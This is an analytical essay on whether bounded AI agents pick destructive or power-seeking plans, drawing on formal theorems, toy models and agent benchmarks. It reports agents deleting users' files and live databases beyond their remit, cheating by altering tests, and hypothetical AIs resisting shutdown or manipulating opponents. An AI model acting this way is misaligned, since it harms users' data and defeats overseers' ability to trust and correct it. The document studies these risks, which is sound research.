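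Counting outcomes also differs from counting plans. One of Turner and Tadepalli's agents picks a final screen at random from those it could reach after 1,000 steps, then chooses a way to get there. If most of those screens lie outside the first room, the agent usually leaves the room. An agent that pressed buttons at random would probably die early or never find the way out. So plans that leave the room could be rare among button sequences, even if they lead to most of the reachable screens. The theorem weights outcomes evenly, which amounts to one particular weighting of plans and assumes that the agent can reach whatever outcome it picks.

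The number of outcomes also depends on how someone describes them. Thorstad shows this with his Dreamland Problem. In the earlier theorem, agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state that leads nowhere. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

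The same trick works on the two doors. If five kinds of sheep-counting replace the single outcome behind door A, a satisficer with one acceptable outcome goes through A for five of the seven possible goals.

Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is that most agents would indeed count sheep, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep states are much alike and value them similarly. He finds the second more plausible, and it means that counting states doesn't predict what the agent will do. A defender of the theorem could count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent might care about, but someone would have to specify those differences, which again raises the problem of choosing a weighting.

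### Options, power and damage

In these theorems, an agent has power to the extent that it can reach many outcomes. By this standard, Pac-Man seeks power when he avoids a ghost. Thorstad points out that an agent might want options in order to help people. Power in this sense also doesn't have to come at other people's expense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Tarsney expects one agent's power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way.

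Seeking power in this sense can even discourage damage. While all ten folders are on the shared drive, an agent can still choose any of 1,024 sets of deletions. Once it has permanently deleted one folder, only 512 remain available. An agent drawn to the larger set would therefore put off deleting anything for as long as possible. But if the outcomes are the possible states of the drive at the deadline, 992 of the 1,024 lack somebody's data and 32 do not, so the theorem favours damage by 31 to one. Both uses of the theorem are valid, because it applies to any two sets of outcomes that meet its conditions.

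In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also distinguishes options from power. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who has random desires and maximises expected utility. The value she gives each possible world is drawn independently of the others, with the same average. Gallow finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving her own desires in many situations, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

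The last bias is towards door B. Sia is as likely to prefer a to b₁ as the reverse, and likewise for b₂. But if all three values come from the same distribution, a is the best only one time in three. So Gallow confirms that part of Turner and Tadepalli's result, although he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

In Gallow's Russian roulette example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or pull the trigger, which kills her one time in six. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Pulling the trigger can lead to many more choices, so randomly drawn desires make her more likely to pull it at first, despite the risk of death. Gallow also doubts that Sia would have more choices if there were no people, because other agents tend to force decisions on her.

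### How strong the pull is

Even a real bias may be small. Gallow compares it to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but it is still very unlikely. The bias he finds against leaving things to chance can also be small. Suppose Sia has three acts, two with certain results and one that is a coin flip between two other results. If the values she places on the results are all drawn from the same bell curve, she chooses each certain act about 35% of the time and the coin flip about 30%.

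A modest goal can also outweigh any general bias. Gallow points out that if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. But Gallow chooses Sia's desires at random, which produces few goals like this. Under his assumptions, the probability that two worlds have exactly the same value is zero, so Sia is practically never indifferent between outcomes. His results therefore apply to maximisers with unknown goals, and only indirectly to a satisficer that accepts many outcomes.

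Tarsney takes a similar approach but assumes less. His random agent also maximises expected utility, and its goal comes from any distribution that treats the outcomes symmetrically, excludes no kind of goal and almost never scores everything equally. He compares options by the sets of lotteries they make available, where a lottery gives the probability of each outcome. If one option improves on another in every direction, as extra money might, his agent almost certainly takes it. If one option only adds something to what another offers, the agent is more likely to take it but not certain to.

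Most real options cannot be ordered so neatly, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which one his agent is more likely to choose. In a case with ten possible outcomes, his proof compares two options. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each.

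If an agent is easy to please, so that nine outcomes are fine and one is terrible, ruling out the terrible outcome gives it a 100% chance of success, while the other option gives it about 92%. If the agent is hard to please, with one good outcome and nine worthless ones, ruling out a worthless outcome gives it about 11%, while the other option gives it 25%. The two kinds of agent want different kinds of power, and you can't tell which kind you have if you know only that its goal is random.

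Many bounded goals are easy to meet because most outcomes satisfy them. An agent with a routine paperclip order would want to prevent the few ways the order could fail, such as a jammed machine, but it would have little use for the ability to steer the world towards one particular future. That ability matters much more when hardly any outcome meets the goal, as with a cure for cancer.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. Nearly every maximiser would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up too much to get it. As with the 100 stamps, a maximiser with a bounded goal would not make a risky bid for such power if ordinary methods were nearly certain to work. A satisficer might make the bid anyway, and Tarsney's results give no probability for that,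 because they concern agents that always prefer the better chance.

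## How the share changes with task ambition and agent capability

Task ambition is how hard a goal is to reach by ordinary means, and raising it reduces the number of harmless plans that meet the goal. An agent's capability is what it can do and how well, and increasing it can add both harmless and destructive plans. People tend to give harder tasks to more capable agents, so ambition and capability often rise together, but their effects are easier to see separately.

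### Raising the target on the shared drive

The drive still holds five caches and five data folders of 10 gigabytes each. Suppose the agent never deletes more folders than the target requires. The table gives the destructive share for several targets, first with equal weights and then with the careful administrator's factor of one-thousandth for each data folder.

| Target | Possible sets | Harmless sets | Share, equal weights | Share, careful administrator |
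|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 20 GB | 45 | 10 | 77.8% | 0.25% |
| 30 GB | 120 | 10 | 91.7% | 0.5% |
| 40 GB | 210 | 5 | 97.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 GB | 252 | 1 | 99.6% | 2.4% |
| 60 GB | 210 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

For targets up to 50 gigabytes, nearly all of the administrator's destructive share comes from sets with exactly one data folder. If the target takes k folders, there are 5k ÷ (6 − k) of these sets for each harmless one. This ratio is 1 at 10 gigabytes, 5 at 30 and 25 at 50, which makes the share roughly 0.1%, 0.5% and 2.5%. The ratio grows slowly at first and then quickly as the caches run out. To keep the share at 0.1% with a target of 50 gigabytes, the administrator would have to be about 25 times as careful, with a factor of one in 25,000 instead of one in 1,000.

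At 60 gigabytes the caches are not enough, so every successful plan destroys something, however the plans are weighted. This is Turner's case in which the danger comes from attempting the task. A careful agent still destroys less. The administrator's weighting puts 99% of its weight on sets with a single data folder, while an agent that counts all sets equally deletes three data folders on average.

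Someone who tested the careful agent only up to 50 gigabytes would see harm in at most one task in 40, and could easily miss that needing one more folder makes harm certain. On this drive you can predict the problem by counting the caches, but few real tasks allow such a check.

### Where on Ngo's list the argument starts

In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Richard Ngo replaced Wentworth's cure for cancer with a series of other tasks. In order, his list runs:

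- beat a grandmaster at chess
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the United States
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

Each of these tasks can be finished, so the list varies ambition while the goal stays bounded. Wentworth's argument has the same structure for every task, but Ngo thought it clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede it for the galaxy. If he is right, something other than the argument's structure must explain why it would hold for cancer. People need a lot of agency to cure cancer, meaning that they have to set their own subgoals and act on them. But people are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking,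 which is why computers beat them at chess, and Ngo asked why a less agentic system couldn't beat them at curing cancer too.

One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. By this standard, chess is both easy and isolated. Solving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably do it, whereas starting a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the rest of the world.

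An AI system has since helped with the third task on the list. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that checks the logic of proofs, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Claude's plain-language explanation was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to release it.

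This fits Ngo's guess, although the newspaper's account covers the mathematics and not how the system behaved along the way. It also shows how isolation helps, because a computer can check every step of the proof, so nobody has to understand it to know that it is correct. No program can check a business plan like that. But this isolation doesn't extend to the system that looks for the proof. An agent with access to a company's computers could still take machines from other projects to search faster, and the proof would be just as valid.

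Ngo also asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty and not at half, twice or ten times that level. Nobody offered a number, but one commenter tried to name a task that is definitely over the line: creating a billion-dollar company by building a real product in an established industry with many competitors. Without those restrictions, a trading program might be enough. The commenter argued that an AI that can outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general, but allowed that it might realise this and still be too weak to win.

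Another commenter thought the easiest way to a billion-dollar company was to build a modest software business and then cause hyperinflation. An agent with that plan would not need to be any better at running a company, because the goal is a number of dollars and hyperinflation makes each dollar worth less. Similarly, removing a folder of accounts can free as much space as clearing a cache.

### Strong agents and easy tasks

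Several commenters argued that even chess is unsafe. An extremely powerful system that wanted only to beat a grandmaster might collect computers to check its moves, armour its servers so that nobody could switch it off, and drug its opponent. Another commenter imagined an oracle that looks for the plan most likely to work. It advises the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that somebody knows about his affair and loses on purpose.

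These are maximisers, like the first broomstick. A satisficer that accepts a 90% chance of winning could simply play good chess. Ngo instead argued that everyone agrees an arbitrarily powerful optimiser is dangerous. Since it would do undesirable things with almost any task, he said, its behaviour is very little evidence about which tasks are dangerous. He wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do each task would be.

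He compared AI systems with humans, who took over the world before they solved the Riemann hypothesis because evolution suited them better to building civilisations than to mathematics. He hoped that AI systems would be the other way round, with a comparative disadvantage at taking over the world. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports his view, since it came before any AI takeover. He expected this reasoning to stop being useful once systems are general enough to take over easily, even if that isn't what they do best. One commenter added that killing everyone should be easy compared with solving alignment, because people can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and foods, and there are many ways to push the world out of that range.

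The most useful reply compared the task with what the agent already has. If you had to win a chess game, you would buy a copy of the chess program Stockfish rather than spend years learning chess. The commenter asked whether it is easier for the agent to solve the problem directly, with known safe methods and the resources at hand, or to seek power first. An agent with enough resources relative to the problem just solves it, but the commenter thought agents mostly don't have enough "for anything really worth doing".

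### A harmful step that makes later steps easier

A task can also become more ambitious just by getting longer. A toy model from 2024, the murderous shortcut game, shows how much difference this can make. An agent has to place N toy bricks in a row while a human operator is present. At each step it does one of four things at random, independently of its earlier steps:

- It places a normal brick, with probability ¼.
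- It places a wobbly brick, with probability ¼.
- It does nothing, with a probability of almost ½.
- It kills the operator and places a normal brick, with probability p.

Safety training has pushed p down to 10⁻²⁰. Training for success then makes the agent always pick a sequence that finishes the row. The model represents this by discarding every failed sequence and keeping the relative weights of the rest. The indifferent agent chooses in the same way.

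If wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones, killing the operator is one more way to place a brick. The probability that a successful sequence contains no killing is 1 ÷ (1 + 2p)ᴺ. This probability stays above one half until N, the number of bricks, reaches about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, which is more than anyone will ever place.

The result changes completely if the operator is clumsy and knocks the row over whenever it contains a wobbly brick. While the operator is alive, the agent can then use only normal bricks. Once the operator is dead it can use both kinds, so each later step is twice as likely to go well. Compared with a harmless sequence, a killing at step k carries a weight of about 4p × 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ. The 4p is there because the killing takes the place of a normal brick, and the powers of two come from the steps that remain. Adding this up over all the steps gives odds of killing of about 4p(2ᴺ − 1)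 to 1. The exact expression for a successful sequence without a killing is

1 ÷ (1 + 4p((2 + 4p)ᴺ − 1) ÷ (4p + 1))

With p at 10⁻²⁰, the share of successful sequences with a killing depends on N as follows:

| Bricks in the row | Share with a killing |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0045% |
| 60 | 4.4% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 70 | 98% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

Each extra brick doubles the odds of killing, so safety training that made killing a thousand times rarer would offset only ten extra bricks. For a row of 1,000 bricks, p would have to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10³⁰¹, to offset the doubling. Other versions of the game give similar results. For example, if the agent can kill only on its first turn, the odds halve, which offsets one extra brick.

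On the shared drive, deleting one data folder doesn't make the next deletion more likely to work, so the administrator's share grew by a factor of 25 between 10 and 50 gigabytes rather than trillions. The explosive growth requires a harmful step that keeps making later steps more likely to work, such as an agent copying itself onto 1,000 servers, which would help for as long as the copies ran. Longer tasks therefore raise the share of plans that gain power more than the share that only destroy something. On short tasks, a skipped backup seemed far more likely than a takeover, but on long enough tasks this could reverse.

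It also weakens the argument from resistance. Suppose the operator fights back and the attack works only one time in 1,000. In the game, ten bricks' worth of doubling offsets this, so a one-off risk hardly matters on a long task. A continuing risk matters much more. If the police had an even chance of stopping the agent at every brick after the killing, the advantage of the attack would vanish.

The doubling comes from the agent's clumsiness as much as from the operator's impatience. Half of the bricks the agent places are wobbly, and it never learns to avoid them. If only one in 50 were wobbly, killing the operator would raise the chance of success at each later step by about 2%, and the share would reach one half only at around 2,050 bricks. A more patient operator would have a similar effect. With half the bricks still wobbly, but each having only a 2% chance of making the operator knock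 the row over, the share would reach one half at about 4,000 bricks. An agent that could replace a bad brick would do better still, since in the game one mistake ruins the whole row.

The game's creator found the result more interesting than directly concerning, because the model leaves out the shape of the AI's goals, its trained habits and human oversight. The numbers are therefore no guide to real systems. But the model undermines the idea that a very small chance of a harmful action at each step is enough to make a long task safe, if that action helps with everything that follows.

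### What large research projects require

A report posted on LessWrong in 2024 considers tasks people want powerful AI to do, on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, which produced an atomic bomb in three years. It argues that only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of actions succeed in such tasks, and that people can describe the result they want but not the steps to reach it. The obstacles are also varied, and many are new.

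As in the research programme of 30 experiments, nobody can write the whole plan in advance, so the agent has to work out how to respond to each obstacle as it appears. It also has to learn things that nobody taught it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations, because the project needed them. An AI that had to wait for people to decide what it should learn next would work at about the speed of human research.

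The competence described so far becomes dangerous because of how developers train the agent. They reward and correct its behaviour, but many different sets of goals and limits produce the same behaviour in training. In one of the report's examples, developers train a chess program to keep its bishops far apart. If this limit affects only the program's quick judgement of which moves are worth examining, a deeper search for winning moves can override it. In another example, an agent avoids hacking the program that checks its answers only because training gave it the false belief that hacking doesn't work. It loses this restraint when it learns that hacking can work.

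In the earlier formula R ÷ (R + F), R is the number of destructive plans for each harmless one, and F is how much the agent favours each harmless plan. More ambitious tasks raise R. The 2024 report gives a reason to expect them to lower F too, because agents search hardest and learn most during long, unfamiliar work. If the target rose from 30 to 50 gigabytes, the destructive share would rise from 0.5% to 2.4%. If the administrator's factor instead weakened from one-thousandth to one-tenth, the share would rise to 35.5%. Both changes together would raise it to 78%.

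The report is mainly about agents that end up with the wrong goals, which is a larger problem than indifference. An indifferent agent has the intended goal but lacks the intended limits. The report counts missing limits as one way things go wrong, so that part of its case also applies to indifferent agents. Its argument that an agent will want to keep or extend its power is less relevant to an agent that wants one result and then nothing more.

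One critic of the report thought that an AI's limits need not be fixed rules. Its goals and limits could refer to concepts that it refines over time, partly from human feedback. Such limits might improve as the agent learned, and F would then rise with capability. For example, a program that refuses to delete files with "accounts" in the name stops protecting them if someone renames them, but one that refuses to delete whatever people would miss improves as it learns what they would miss.

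Another critic argued that scientific research is more like chess than like acting in the world, and that developers could select an AI's output for its scientific value without the AI considering the output's effects. The reply was that it is hard to keep a system inside such a narrow domain, especially one good enough to do science. A third critic pointed to the Riemann hypothesis. The report counts proving Fermat's Last Theorem as large-scale novel science, yet AI systems had now done something comparable and, as far as anyone could tell, had behaved well. This is fair evidence against treating all novel science as dangerous, but weaker evidence about curing cancer, which needs laboratories, patients and money and so gives an AI many more opportunities to seize resources.

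### Giving the agent more options

Greater capability also changes the count, because an agent with the same 30-gigabyte target can delete more folders. A stolen password might give it access to ten more folders of other people's data, and a tool that recognises rebuildable files might find ten more caches.

| Folders the agent can delete | Share, equal weights | Share, careful administrator |
|---|---|---|
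| 5 caches, 5 data | 91.7% | 0.5% |
| 5 caches, 15 data | 99.1% | 1.5% |
| 15 caches, 5 data | 60.1% | 0.12% |
| 15 caches, 15 data | 88.8% | 0.35% |

Under the administrator's weights, adding ten destructive options triples the share of destructive plans, while adding ten safe ones cuts it to less than a quarter of its original value. Adding ten of each lowers the share a little, because three caches are easier to find among 15 than among five. With very many folders of each kind, the share levels off at 87.5% under equal weights and about 0.3% under the administrator's.

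Extra safe options matter most when the task is nearly out of reach. With a target of 60 gigabytes, the administrator's share was 100%. Adding a sixth cache lowers it to 2.9%, even though only one harmless set exists. With equal weights, the share is still 99.8% after adding the cache, because the agent is not inclined to choose the safe option.

Most capabilities give an agent both safe and destructive options. Permission to clear a cache usually lets the agent delete other data too, and skill at finding weaknesses in software helps with both repair and attack. A firm can still influence the share of destructive options, for example by granting access only to the cache directories.

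### Trying the mild plans first

An agent could try plans in order from the mildest to the most extreme, rather than at random, and stop at the first that works. On the shared drive, it would try every set of caches before touching anyone's data. For goals of up to 50 gigabytes, its destructive share would be zero, however many data folders it could reach.

In a forum exchange about planning software, one participant asked how you would know that a planner that works fine now will keep producing moderate plans when it has more options and resources. The other answered that more resources can't cause trouble, because the agent still stops at the first plan that works. More options can, they said, because the order in which it considers plans may be right for the old options and wrong for the new ones.

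The point about resources holds only if some mild plan works. If a million mild plans all fail and the agent has time to try only a million, it gives up without harming anyone. With twice the time, it would reach the extreme plans. The remedy is to add the option of reporting that the task can't be done, placed after the mild plans and before the destructive ones. At 60 gigabytes, the agent would then stop and ask. An agent that draws plans at random gains less from this option, because it would sometimes give up on tasks it could finish.

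New options are harder to rank correctly. Suppose the firm adds a command that moves old folders to an archive, and the archive erases everything after 30 days. The command looks milder than deleting a cache, so the agent ranks it first and uses it every time, whereas an agent that drew plans at random would use it only occasionally. Ranking therefore removes most of the harm when the order is right, but can do more harm than random choice when it is wrong. If each new option had an independent 1% chance of meeting the goal, doing serious harm and ranking above every harmless plan, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 10% with ten new options and 63% with 100.

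The order can also fail without anyone adding an option. In the exchange, a man named Lawrence asks an AI to get him a cheeseburger with at least 90% probability, but the local burger place is closed. The next simplest plan is to use a couple more computers for planning. The AI tells those computers to make the probability as high as possible, which is slightly simpler than capping it at 90% and no worse by the standard of the original goal. The bounded agent has thus built an unbounded one through a step that looked mild.

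The participant who proposed the ordering thought the problem was slightly simpler than describing everything people value, because the agent needs to know only the cost of each plan. If Lawrence offers up to $10 for a hamburger, the agent either finds a plan that costs less or tells him that it can't. Overestimating the cost would also be acceptable, since it would only make the agent give up too often. But the cost has to cover everything people care about. It isn't obvious, for example, what it costs for the AI to post a message to the burger company to get a coupon. The other participant noted that any action, even clicking a link, can have extreme consequences. Yudkowsky's objection to lists of prohibitions applies to cost estimates too.

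### Agents that can do many things at once

Gallow's milk example suggested that a modest goal can protect people because hoarding resources takes time. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give a reason to doubt that this protection lasts. They are answering Sharadin's objection that gaining extreme power generally does little more for a goal than gaining a moderate amount, and that it has drawbacks. A specialised method also often works better than a general one like seeking power.

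They reply that an agent that can do enough things per unit of time can use the best method for its task and, without slowing down, also seek power as a less effective extra. In the same way, drinking water may be the most important thing a person does to stay alive, but people look after their health in other ways too. A single course of action might even do both, helping with the task now and adding to the agent's power over time.

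The reply is strongest for what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call open-ended goals, like maximising pleasure, which have no limits in time or space. A goal like having fun tonight is closed-ended, and extreme power does little to help achieve it. Most bounded goals are closer to closed-ended ones. An agent that only has to deliver one quart of milk may have time for many side projects but no reason to start them.

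A maximiser's reason for choosing a destructive plan would be a tiny gain in certainty, as in the example of the 100 stamps. Speed removes the delay, but people might still stop the agent before the milk arrives, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a sufficiently superior system could easily overcome them.

An indifferent satisficer has no reason to start or avoid side projects, so whether it starts them depends on how it weights the plans that meet its goal. Suppose its plans tend to fill the time available, and each extra action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm. An agent with time for ten extra actions would do serious harm in about 1% of tasks. An agent that worked a hundred times as fast would have time for 1,000 and do serious harm in about 63%. An agent whose plans end when the goal is met avoids this risk. A short time limit therefore restrains a fast agent less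 than it restrains a person, and a limit on the number of actions would be a better safeguard.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider agents that act from learned habits. They expect very capable systems to plan, because planning works better than habits in unfamiliar situations. They argue that even an agent that couldn't plan might seek power, because training keeps the habits that help to achieve goals. If so, learned habits are less reassuring than Amodei's account suggests.

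### Whether capability relative to the task is what counts

The commenter who brought up Stockfish implied that danger depends on the agent's resources compared with the problem, but the share can rise even when both grow in proportion. If the shared drive is doubled to ten caches and ten data folders, and the target to 60 gigabytes, the agent still needs three-fifths of the caches, but the administrator's share rises from 0.5% to 1.2%. With 50 folders of each kind and a target of 300 gigabytes, it reaches 6.9%. A longer task gives the agent more chances to include something harmful, even if the harmless options grow in proportion.

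The share of destructive plans would stay level only if the agent also became more careful at each step, or checked the finished plan as a whole. The murderous shortcut game is a more extreme case of the same effect, because its harmful step also makes the rest of the task easier.

The share depends on how much capability helps ordinary plans and how much it helps destructive ones, so general capability is also the wrong thing to compare with the task. The earlier formula for plans that seize resources separates these two effects. For example, suppose one in 1,000 plans for a hard task seizes resources, and three agents attempt that task with invented success rates.

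| Agent | Ordinary plans succeed | Seizing plans succeed | Share of successes that seized resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Stronger | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 33% |
| Very strong | 9 in 10 | Always | 0.11% |

The stronger agent is ten times as good at ordinary work as the weak one but 500 times as good at seizing resources, so a much larger share of the plans that meet its goal are destructive. The very strong agent has little need to seize anything, though a maximiser would still do so every time. On a fixed task, the share can therefore rise with capability and later fall. The dangerous agents are those that can succeed by taking resources but mostly fail at ordinary work.

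But once an agent can do one job by ordinary means, somebody will ask it for a harder one, which may put it back in the middle row. The commenter's remark about anything worth doing is plausible for research that nobody has managed before. It is much less plausible for ordering paperclips or clearing a full disk, tasks that people also give to capable agents because it is cheap and convenient.

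## How often tested AI agents take destructive routes

Researchers have put AI agents through thousands of tasks and counted how often the agents did harm. Each run works like one of the draws that define the destructive share, in that the agent settles on a plan and somebody checks whether it met the goal and what it damaged. The fraction of runs that take a harmful route therefore depends on how training weighted the possible plans, on the prompt, and on the software that connects the model to its tools. It doesn't measure what fraction of the possible plans are harmful. An agent that does harm in 5% of runs might have a thousand harmful routes for each safe one and mostly avoid them.

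Early tests used games. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, puts agents in text adventures where unethical behaviour often helps a player collect achievements. According to *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), agents in these games often chose deceptive, power-seeking or harmful actions to raise their reward. Games also let researchers compare a trained agent with a player that picks options at random, with equal probability, and the difference shows what training added or removed. But a random player seldom wins, so its record shows how often plans in general are destructive, not how often successful plans are.

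Newer tests let agents run real commands on a copy of a computer system. Random typing would achieve nothing there, so these tests have no baseline of random actions.

### Tasks with a safe route and a harmful one

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that closely resembles the shared drive. Agents were asked to tidy a folder of five files: two project documents, two pieces of trash and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products deleted the passwords. When the request was terser, one of them, Claude Code, deleted all five files.

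The success check requires only that one particular piece of trash is gone. Of the 32 possible sets of deletions, 16 pass, and only two of those spare both the documents and the passwords. With every passing set weighted equally, 87.5% are destructive. Three of the four agents tested took a destructive route, which is close to that share, but four runs is a very small sample.

The rates are much lower on the full benchmark, which has 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs. Agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. Qu and colleagues accepted a task only if an agent could finish it without overstepping, so a safe route always existed. They also required that a scripted cautious agent do less damage than a scripted reckless one, so every task contains some temptation to overstep. Everyday work contains less, so agents presumably overstep less often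 there.

Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of a set of matched tasks when the prompt listed what it was allowed to touch, and in 17.1% when the prompt had no such list. The reported statistics suggest that the comparison used only 70 to 76 pairs of tasks, so 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. But the gap is too large to be chance, and Qu and colleagues found increases of 12 to 17 percentage points with other models too when the list was removed. They see this as a problem for testing, because a test whose prompt states the limits no longer measures whether the agent can work them out for itself. Listing the limits is also an easy precaution for anyone who can do so in advance.

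The surrounding software mattered even more. In the three products that let the agent carry on by default, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. In OpenHands, which stops to ask, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. The tasks were the same, so R, the number of destructive plans for each harmless one, hardly changed. In the formula R ÷ (R + F), moving from 27.7% to 1.1% requires F, the agent's preference for each harmless plan, to be about 34 times as large. Part of that increase comes from the extra option of asking. The calculation is rough because it treats the whole benchmark as one task, but it shows that two agents can be compared on the same tasks even though nobody knows R.

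These rates count every run in which an agent overstepped, whether or not it finished the job. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recorded success and harm together. On average, four leading agents completed 95.1% of its 150 coding tasks, and in 58.2% of all tasks they both succeeded and caused a specific harm. About 61% of their successes were therefore destructive.

In one task, the user wanted a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run several times without adding the same lines twice. The agent met this condition by emptying the first file after copying it, which the user had not asked for. The damage is local, and the plan is short, like the server update without a backup.

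The 61% is not an estimate for ordinary coding, because the benchmark's tasks were selected for leading an agent to do harm. Chen and colleagues had an AI model reword existing tasks slightly, for example by leaving a limit unstated or giving the agent more discretion, and write a check for one particular harm in each. A weaker agent then tried the task. If it failed or did no harm, the model reworded the task again, up to five attempts in all. The researchers kept only the 1,046 versions where the weaker agent succeeded and did the harm. Other AI models scored these for quality, and the best 150 became the benchmark.

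The result therefore measures only how often strong agents fall into traps that have already caught weaker ones. If one ordinary task in 50 contained such a trap, and agents did no harm on the rest, they would do harm on about 1.2% of all tasks. Nobody has measured how common the traps are. On the other hand, each check looks for a single harm, so Chen and colleagues would have missed any other damage.

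*SNARE* (2026) describes a test that adapts its scenarios to draw out overstepping, with 10,000 runs across 20 combinations of agent and model. An adaptive search would probably find more overstepping than a fixed list of scenarios, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those of Qu and colleagues.

Deciding what counts as harm is also difficult. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces 201 tasks and treats any change the user didn't authorise as collateral damage, so someone has to specify which records the agent may edit, which fields may change and whether it may notify anyone. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses AI judges to score separately how far the agent went beyond what a reasonable user would think they had authorised, and how serious and reversible the consequences were. Separate scores are useful because renaming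 a variable that nobody mentioned oversteps the request but isn't destructive in the sense used here. A benchmark that reports only overstepping probably overstates the destructive share.

Some agents have caused this kind of damage outside tests. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment in 2025, and an agent in the code editor Cursor that erased a firm's live database and the backup stored beside it in 2026. The firm was called PocketOS. These cases show that the harm in the tests is realistic, but estimating how often it happens would also require a count of the jobs that went well.

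### Tasks that agents can pass only by breaking the rules

On the shared drive with a target of 60 gigabytes, every successful plan destroyed somebody's data, and the only safe choice was to give up. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains coding tasks with the same structure. The researchers altered some unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should, making them contradict the written description of the task. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent that obeys must fail. If breaking the rules counts as destructive, every success is destructive by construction, and the pass rate shows how often the agent breaks the rules instead of declining. The harm is mild and local. A developer receives code that seems to work and doesn't.

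OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. It passed 54% in a set with a different kind of contradiction, and only 2.9% on short programming puzzles. Projects with many files offer more ways around a test, but the agents also had more tools for the projects than for the puzzles, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap.

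An agent also needs skill to pass, so a weak one that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as an honest one. This may partly explain why more capable models generally had higher cheating rates. However, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than its older, less capable Sonnet 3.7.

As in the tidying tests, the prompt had a large effect. On one set of puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%. On the larger projects, a similar change in prompt had a much smaller effect, with cheating falling from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Opus 4.1.

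Zhong and colleagues also gave the agents a phrase they could submit to hand the task back to a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed far less. The OpenAI models seem to have broken the rules partly because they had no other way to end the task, which supports the earlier suggestion that an agent should always be able to report that a job can't be done. Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered their scores on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests lowered those scores less, though some agents found other ways to cheat.

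On tasks like these, how the agent chooses its route clearly matters a great deal. A few sentences in a prompt moved the rate from 92% to 1%, and Sonnet 4.6's rate differed between products. Neither would happen if nearly all routes were destructive and the way of choosing made no difference, as the comparison between planning and gas in two containers suggests. The comparison could still hold for goals where safe successes are extremely rare and the agent doesn't stop. None of the tests covers that case, because both kinds offer an easy safe choice, either an ordinary route or stopping.

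### One model against the next

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, looked for rule-breaking in its own cybersecurity tests. These tasks have a stated scope, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as a shortcut that goes outside the scope or that the rules forbid. Every model AISI examined tried it at least some of the time. The Decoder gives the rates:

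| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
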